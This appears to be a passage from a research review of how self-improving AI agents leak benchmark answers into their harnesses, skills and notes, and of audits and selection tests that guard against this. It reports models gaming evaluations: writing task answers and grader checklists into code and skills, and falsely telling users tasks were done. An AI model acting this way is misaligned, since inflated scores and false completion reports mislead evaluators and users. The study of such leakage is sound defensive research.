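| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 | −13.8 to −4.8 |

The two gains of about 5 points are good evidence of transfer to new tasks from the same benchmarks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all of the gain came from tasks where the original program had crashed or run out of time. The model had learned to shorten long outputs, set time limits and compress its history. These changes contain no answers and can help with any task where the same problems occur.

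On five other benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness raised the average score by 12.5 points, mostly because of BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching about 100,000 web pages. The score there rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness had crashed on 65 of the 100 tasks because the search results were too long, and the new one solved 57 of those 65. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was only 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. How much a procedure helps on new tasks therefore depends on how often those tasks need it, as well as on how general it is.

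### Answers written into the code

In an earlier experiment by Xu, a search did store answers. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its harness using only GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone apps. Each of the 60 training tasks came up twice during the search.

| Search | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 31.7% | 44.0% |
| Ten rounds of 12 attempts | 55.0% | 47.0% |
| Five rounds of 24 attempts | 48.3% | 54.0% |

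During the ten-round search, the model wrote the text and reference answers of training tasks into the code. That version gained 23 points on the training tasks but only 3 on the held-out ones. In a search that gave it more attempts to read per round, the model learned how to format replies and tool calls, which helped more on held-out tasks. Each search ran only once, and repeated searches with the same settings differed by up to 13 points on GAIA2 in a related experiment, so the 7-point difference in held-out scores could be chance.

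A harness can also overfit without storing answers. In a search with small rounds that mixed GAIA2 and Terminal-Bench tasks, the model reduced its questions to the user to one fixed sentence. The resulting harness solved 3 of the 20 held-out tasks that required asking for clarification, while the harness from the ten-round search on GAIA2 alone solved 14.

A held-out set should therefore cover every task family, including those missing from the training tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol later continued its main search on a new benchmark, with a few old tasks mixed in. The last round included four GAIA2 tasks, from three of its five categories. After reading those attempts, the model added a rule that ended a task as soon as the agent messaged the user. The number of held-out tasks solved in those three categories stayed at 38 of 60. In the other two, it fell from 9 of 40 to zero, mainly because one category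 requires the agent to keep working after its first message. A test set limited to the first three categories would not have shown this drop.

### Trajectories and insights

A test can also draw its notes entirely from other benchmarks. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this with six coding benchmarks, whose tasks ranged from short programming exercises to machine-learning research. For each benchmark, the agent could retrieve three notes from a collection based on the other five. Stored answers could therefore help only if two benchmarks shared near-duplicate tasks.

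The researchers compared four formats. Trajectories contain the agent's commands and their results. Workflows keep only the reusable actions, summaries describe what happened and why, and insights give general advice without naming files or other details. The score is the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Notes | All six benchmarks | Terminal-Bench 2 | MLGym-Bench |
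|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 31.5% | 66.7% |
| Trajectories | 53.4% | 27.0% | 58.3% |
| Workflows | 53.8% | 34.8% | 58.3% |
| Summaries | 54.6% | 37.1% | 66.7% |
| Insights | 56.0% | 36.0% | 75.0% |

The overall score rises as the notes become more general. Kim and colleagues conclude that concrete details distract the agent on unfamiliar tasks, while habits such as checking the result carry over. The pattern fits that explanation, but the differences are small. The percentages correspond to 257 of 491 tasks solved without notes, 262 with trajectories and 275 with insights. If we treat the runs as independent, the margin of error is about 6 points, more than the 3.7-point gain from insights. On MLGym-Bench, the scores imply that the agent solved 8 of 12 tasks without notes, 7 with trajectories and 9 with insights. The gain from insights is more credible because two other models also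 improved, by 2.6 and 1.8 points.

More detailed records can do better within a single benchmark. In the ALFWorld ablation, records of past runs beat three systems' general notes by a wide margin. The two results are compatible, because details that help with a similar task may be irrelevant or misleading on a different one. A comparison on one benchmark could therefore favour the format that transfers worst.

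### Notes that go out of date

A procedure that works on new tasks can still fail when the tools change. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a simulated calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one calendar stored participants in a field called "attendees", and the other called it "guests". An agent first completed one task, then received a similar one, such as scheduling a different event. The second task used either the same version or the other one, and the agent was not told if it had changed. Agents in a control group did only the second task.

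The researchers tested six models. In one set of experiments, the documentation gave the permitted range of a value but not its meaning, for example whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time. Those with experience of the same version of the tool always succeeded, but those with experience of the other version succeeded only 23% of the time. Since the second task always had new values, the experience was a procedure that worked for any task on one version, rather than a stored answer. Agents using it would have scored perfectly on a held-out set from that version.

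With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on how the interface presented the change, but agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49%. Experienced agents looked at the documentation before their first change in at most 6% of runs. Some repeated the old field name even when the tool's current definition listed the new one.

The services accepted outdated requests without an error message, which made these mistakes hard to notice. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation and outdated experience, the agent told the user that the task was done. A tool that rejected the old field would have given the agent a reason to check. Xu and colleagues found the same failure when they stored the experience in memory files, retrieved notes or reusable skills instead of the conversation.

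Whether such notes are worth keeping depends on how often the tools change. Let c be the chance that the tool has changed since the agent learned to use it. With incomplete documentation, the expected success rate is

```
with old experience:   (1 − c) × 100% + c × 23%
without experience:    63%
```

The expected scores with and without the experience are equal when the chance of a change, c, is 37/77, or about 48%, so the experience is worth using if a change is less likely than that. With complete documentation, the experience adds much less. Even when the lowest score without experience (88%) is compared with the highest score with outdated experience (49%), using the old experience lowers the expected score once the chance of a change exceeds 12/51, or about 24%.

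## Rules and audits that keep answers out of notes

Held-out tasks reveal stored answers only after a system has written its notes, but designers can also try to keep answers out from the start. Telling the model to do so in its prompt isn't enough, since GPT-4o stored the solution to the problem 6 8 8 12 despite such an instruction. Stronger measures check the notes against a rule, or keep a change only if it helps on other questions.

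### What SkillsBench forbids

The most detailed rules apply to skills, which are folders containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts or reference material. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured how much agents gain from them on 87 tasks. With skills that people had selected, the average pass rate over 18 combinations of model and agent program rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. If those skills contained answers, the gain would show only that agents can follow instructions. The rules therefore forbid:

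- filenames, paths and identifiers from the task
- constants and other values from its specification
- exact command sequences that solve it
- references to particular test cases, and expected outputs

A skill must also apply to a class of tasks, explain how to approach them, and be written independently of the benchmark.

An automated reviewer built on Anthropic's Claude Code checks each submission for leaked answers, and people review what passes. Li and colleagues accepted 87 of 400 submissions. They don't report how many they rejected for leaked answers or how many leaks the reviewer missed, so its accuracy is unknown. They also reject tasks on which skills make no measurable difference, but a skill that contains the answer makes a large difference and easily passes that test, which makes the reviewer's accuracy more important.

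Without such rules, models sometimes write answers into skills. In a further experiment, a model inspected each task and wrote its own skills, which a fresh session then used. The prompt forbade solving the task but not including task-specific details. These skills lowered the pass rate by 8 to 12 points compared with no skills. The clearest success was on a task about stopping a web page from shifting as it loads. In its skill, the model named the page's faulty components and listed every element that the grader checks, which Li and colleagues call an answer key. The agent passed with this skill but failed with the official one, which gave general guidance. The researchers examined only twelve runs, chosen for their extreme results, so it is unknown how often models write such skills.

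*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same rule for research tasks in materials science and biology. The text of the skills is private, so outsiders can't check whether it follows the rule. The same experts contribute both the tasks and the skills, so the skills lack the independence that SkillsBench requires. SkillBuffBench has four tasks so far and no results.

### SkillRevise's manual audit

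*SKILLREVISE* (2026) describes a system that improves skills written by a model. After an agent attempts a task with a skill, the system uses the grader's feedback to rewrite the skill, up to three times. It stops once the agent passes, and it keeps the best version. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 53 of 86 SkillsBench tasks, up from 31.

The system revises and scores each skill on the same task, so a stored answer would raise the score just as a good procedure would. Four other models also improved with GPT-5.5's skills, but they attempted the same tasks, so stored answers could explain those gains too. The audit is therefore important evidence about whether the skills contain answers.

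The researchers read a sample of the skills that the system kept from three benchmarks, the records that justified the edits, and general principles learned from ALFWorld. They excluded raw logs and failed drafts, which may contain task details. During a repair, the system may use the task's files and the grader's error messages, but the finished skill must not contain final answers, exact patches, hidden tests, or filenames and constants that only this task needs. In one task, a checkout page took 916 milliseconds to respond, over the limit of 800. The published excerpt of the revised skill recommends finding the project's timing thresholds before editing anything and doesn't mention 800.

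*SKILLREVISE* reports an audit that found no direct answer leakage. But it doesn't say how many skills the researchers read or how they chose them, so the result is hard to weigh. If a random sample of 20 skills contains no answers, up to 14% of all the skills could still contain answers, at 95% confidence. If a random sample of 100 contains none, the limit falls to 3%.

The system's own diagnoses suggest that overly narrow content was common while skills were being revised. It labelled the current skill too specific in 54 of 208 diagnoses and recorded hard-coding or overfitting in up to 12 of 122 revisions. These figures include drafts that the system later discarded, and a skill can be too specific without containing an answer. The researchers call the audit a qualitative safeguard and warn that the grader's feedback can still encourage overfitting.

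### A fact that is also an answer

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "What is the density of aluminium in grams per cubic centimetre?" and the notes contain the line "Aluminium has a density of 2.7 g/cm³." The line answers the question, but it also helps a model work out that a 20 cm³ aluminium part weighs 54 grams.

SkillsBench's rules conflict over a line that states a material's density. The ban on expected outputs excludes it, while the requirement that a skill serve a class of tasks allows it. An independent author might include the line, since any engineering handbook lists the density. SkillRevise's audit rejects target values but permits constants that a reusable procedure needs, so the verdict depends on which of these the auditor considers the density to be. Changing the line to "look up the density of the material" would satisfy both sets of rules, but wouldn't help a model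 that can't look it up.

It makes more sense to keep the fact in the notes and either exclude the question it answers from the score or withhold the fact only when that question comes up. The remaining score then shows whether the fact helps on other questions.

In a harder, real case from SkillsBench, the task was to calculate the mass of a scanned object. One model's self-written skill assumed that the file's coordinates were in millimetres and included a conversion by a factor of 1,000. Two runs used it and got a mass that was wrong by that factor. The official skill's advice was that no conversion was needed. Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the grader to accept the millimetre interpretation as well. The official advice had therefore matched the only reading the grader accepted at first, although both were acceptable. A search for forbidden filenames and constants wouldn't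 have caught that advice.

### Keeping only the edits that raise a score

Another approach is to test an edit's effect, whatever the edit contains. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) divides a benchmark's questions into training, selection and test splits. An agent attempts a batch of training questions using a document of instructions. A second model, the optimizer, reads the successes and failures and proposes edits. The system merges the proposals, filters out those specific to one example, and applies a limited number. The agent then answers the selection questions with the edited document, and the system keeps the new version only if the score is strictly higher. The system uses the test split only for the final measurement.

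The answer to a training question doesn't help with the selection questions unless one of them is a near-duplicate. An edit that adds only that answer should leave the score unchanged, apart from chance, and fail the test. But the system judges several edits together, so an answer can get into the notes along with a useful rule. Edits that exploit grader quirks or dataset artifacts can also pass, as they can on any split of one benchmark.

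With GPT-5.5, the average test-split score over six benchmarks rose by 23.5 points, and the score on spreadsheet tasks rose from 41.8% to 80.7%. Copied training answers can't explain such gains unless the training and test splits share many near-duplicates. Yang and colleagues also describe the final documents as procedural, based on case studies from each benchmark.

Some systems are less strict. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which compares five methods, notes that one of them, SkillX, accepts changes without testing whether they improve performance. *Branch2Skill* (2026) accepts any version that lowers none of its chosen validation scores. A stored answer that doesn't affect those scores would pass this rule but fail SkillOpt's.

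### How repeated selection overfits

A selection split becomes less reliable each time a system uses it, for the same reason that the best of several checkpoints looks better than it is. If a system has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its best score across 20 useless edits will average about 59%. If it keeps every edit that beats the current score, about two of the 20 will enter the document, but the improvement won't carry over to new questions.

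The highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, identify another problem with SkillOpt's rule. It accepts any edit that fixes more selection questions than it breaks, even one that fixes nine and breaks eight. With DeepSeek-V4, accepted edits broke 4.8% of the previously solved items on one benchmark and 42.8% on another. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because an agent can fail a question on a second attempt even with the same instructions.

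SAGE applies a statistical test to the questions whose results changed after an edit, rather than comparing averages. In its simplest form, the test assumes that a useless edit is equally likely to fix or break each of these questions. If eight results changed, there would then be a 36% chance of at least five fixes, but only a 0.4% chance of eight. SAGE accepts an edit only if so many fixes would be sufficiently unlikely by chance and the edit breaks few solved questions.

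Wang and colleagues tested this with four models on five benchmarks. SAGE caused fewer previously solved questions to fail than SkillOpt's rule did in 19 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs, and it achieved the highest final score in all 20. The final scores are the better evidence, because a system that rejected every edit would not cause any solved questions to fail.

Even this test can let useless edits through, because it is applied to each one separately. With a 5% threshold, up to two of 40 useless edits would pass on average. *SkillSpec* (2026) accepts only updates that several executions confirm. This reduces the effect of chance variation in the agent's behaviour, but it can't correct for a selection split that happens to favour an edit. Fresh selection questions would help with both, though most benchmarks have few extra questions.

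### Pressure toward broader rules

A system can try to avoid writing a narrow rule instead of waiting for it to fail a test. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies automatic methods that rewrite a prompt in response to a model's mistakes. Such prompts tend to grow longer and accumulate rules that fit particular examples. In a counting task, a narrow rule would be to count tomatoes as vegetables, while a broad one would be to list every item before giving the total.

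They describe the problem with a formula, in which the scope of a rule is the degree to which it applies across the range of inputs, from 0 to 1:

```
inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope)
```

A 100-token prompt whose rules have an average scope of 0.8 gets 20. If narrow additions lengthen it to 400 tokens and reduce the average scope to 0.3, it gets 280. In principle, the aim is to minimise training errors plus a penalty proportional to this number. In practice, nobody can measure scope exactly, so TextReg relies on a language model's judgement in three steps:

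1. Before each rewrite, the model sorts the suggested corrections into general rules, patches for particular cases, and matters of style. It keeps only the general rules. A record of rules that have come up repeatedly helps it decide.
2. After the rewrite, the system measures how much the prompt has grown, and the model judges whether its rules have become narrower. If either has happened, the model writes an instruction to shorten or generalise the prompt.
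3. The next rewrite follows both the corrections and that instruction, but the corrections take priority. A specific rule can therefore survive if the task needs it.

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, puzzles about tracking three shuffled objects, and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They tested the prompts on versions of the puzzles with five or seven objects, and on two other arithmetic benchmarks. TextGrad and REVOLVE are earlier prompt optimisers, and the plain prompt only asks the model to reason step by step. The table shows the published accuracies averaged over four small models and the two test sets in each group.

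| Prompt | Logic puzzles | Shuffled objects | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.3% | 54.3% | 91.5% |
| TextGrad | 48.0% | 58.5% | 88.9% |
| REVOLVE | 49.1% | 60.5% | 90.8% |
| TextReg | 54.2% | 66.2% | 91.4% |

The older optimizers did worse than the plain prompt on logic puzzles and arithmetic, so optimization had made the prompts less useful outside the training tasks. TextReg avoided this loss, but it beat the plain prompt by a wide margin only on shuffled objects. The largest gains that Fu and colleagues report, 11.8 points over TextGrad and 16.5 over REVOLVE, each come from a single combination of model and task.

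Removing any of the three steps lowered accuracy on the puzzles for all four models, which suggests that each step contributes. But the test puzzles are larger versions of the training tasks, so the two are still fairly similar. The researchers leave instructions for agents to future work, and it is still unknown whether the method would help a system that writes notes during a test.

### The details that rules remove

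A strict rule would often remove the details that make a skill useful. On the ten SkillsBench tasks where skills helped most, the pass rate rose by an average of 67 points. Li and colleagues found that these skills contained scripts with calibrated default settings, the right data sources and their quirks, and the exact file format the grader checks. The file format counts as a grader quirk unless the task or professional practice calls for it.

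One of the ten tasks was to identify flood risks from records of river flow. The skill named the US Geological Survey's standard statistical distribution and gave the function calls needed to fit it. The pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. A vaguer instruction, such as "Use a suitable distribution", would be safer from an auditor's point of view but would probably have helped much less. Detail is also easy to lose by accident, as when repeated rewriting spoiled GPT-5.4's notes on problems it had already solved.

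General advice can make an agent perform worse. In one of SkillRevise's tasks, an agent without a skill correctly found the filler words in a video. When given a general workflow for processing media, it produced a clip of the wrong length, and none of the revisions fixed this.

### Answers in other words or in code

Searching notes for the exact expected answer misses answers written in another form. A search for 204 won't find "12 × 17", and a search for a filename won't find "the third file in the folder". Answers can be even harder to find in a script, for example in a default setting that is correct for only one task. Models do put answers in code, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in its harness for GAIA2.

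Research on leaked passwords and keys suggests how much a text-only audit could miss. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) cites a study that found such secrets exposed in 520 of 17,022 sampled skills. In 76.3% of the cases, finding the leak required reading both the instructions and the code together. This figure is only a rough guide, because benchmark answers may be easier or harder to find than passwords.

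Automated reviewers can also disagree with experts. The survey describes an audit of 75 medical research skills in which agreement between automated and expert ratings was only 0.449, where 1 would be perfect. That audit assessed whether the skills were ready for release, not whether they contained answers, so a leakage reviewer needs its own test. Researchers could plant known answers, some of them paraphrased or coded, in some skills and count how many the reviewer catches. They should also count how many harmless facts it rejects.

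Running the skill can reveal stored answers that researchers miss when reading its code. If they change the values in a task and the script still returns 204, it probably contains a stored answer.

### Labelled answers

Removing stored answers can be a mistake when the same tasks recur. If a third of the questions at a help desk have come up before, and the system answers 95% of those correctly with stored answers but only 70% without them, deleting the answers would lower its overall accuracy by about 8 points.

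A system could instead label each answer with the question it came from, the date, and whether anyone has checked it. Researchers could then exclude the labelled answers when measuring transfer and keep them for ordinary use. The date would also help because an answer like "customer 118 placed 14 orders in March" may become wrong if someone corrects the records.

Dong, Wei and colleagues plan a similar separation in *SkillBuffBench*. They will take their main results from runs without memory and report runs with memory separately, because a later attempt can read what an earlier successful one recorded. Separating individual notes is harder because each note must be labeled correctly. If a curator files an answer under "strategies", the answer stays available during the transfer test, so the test still needs tasks with new values.
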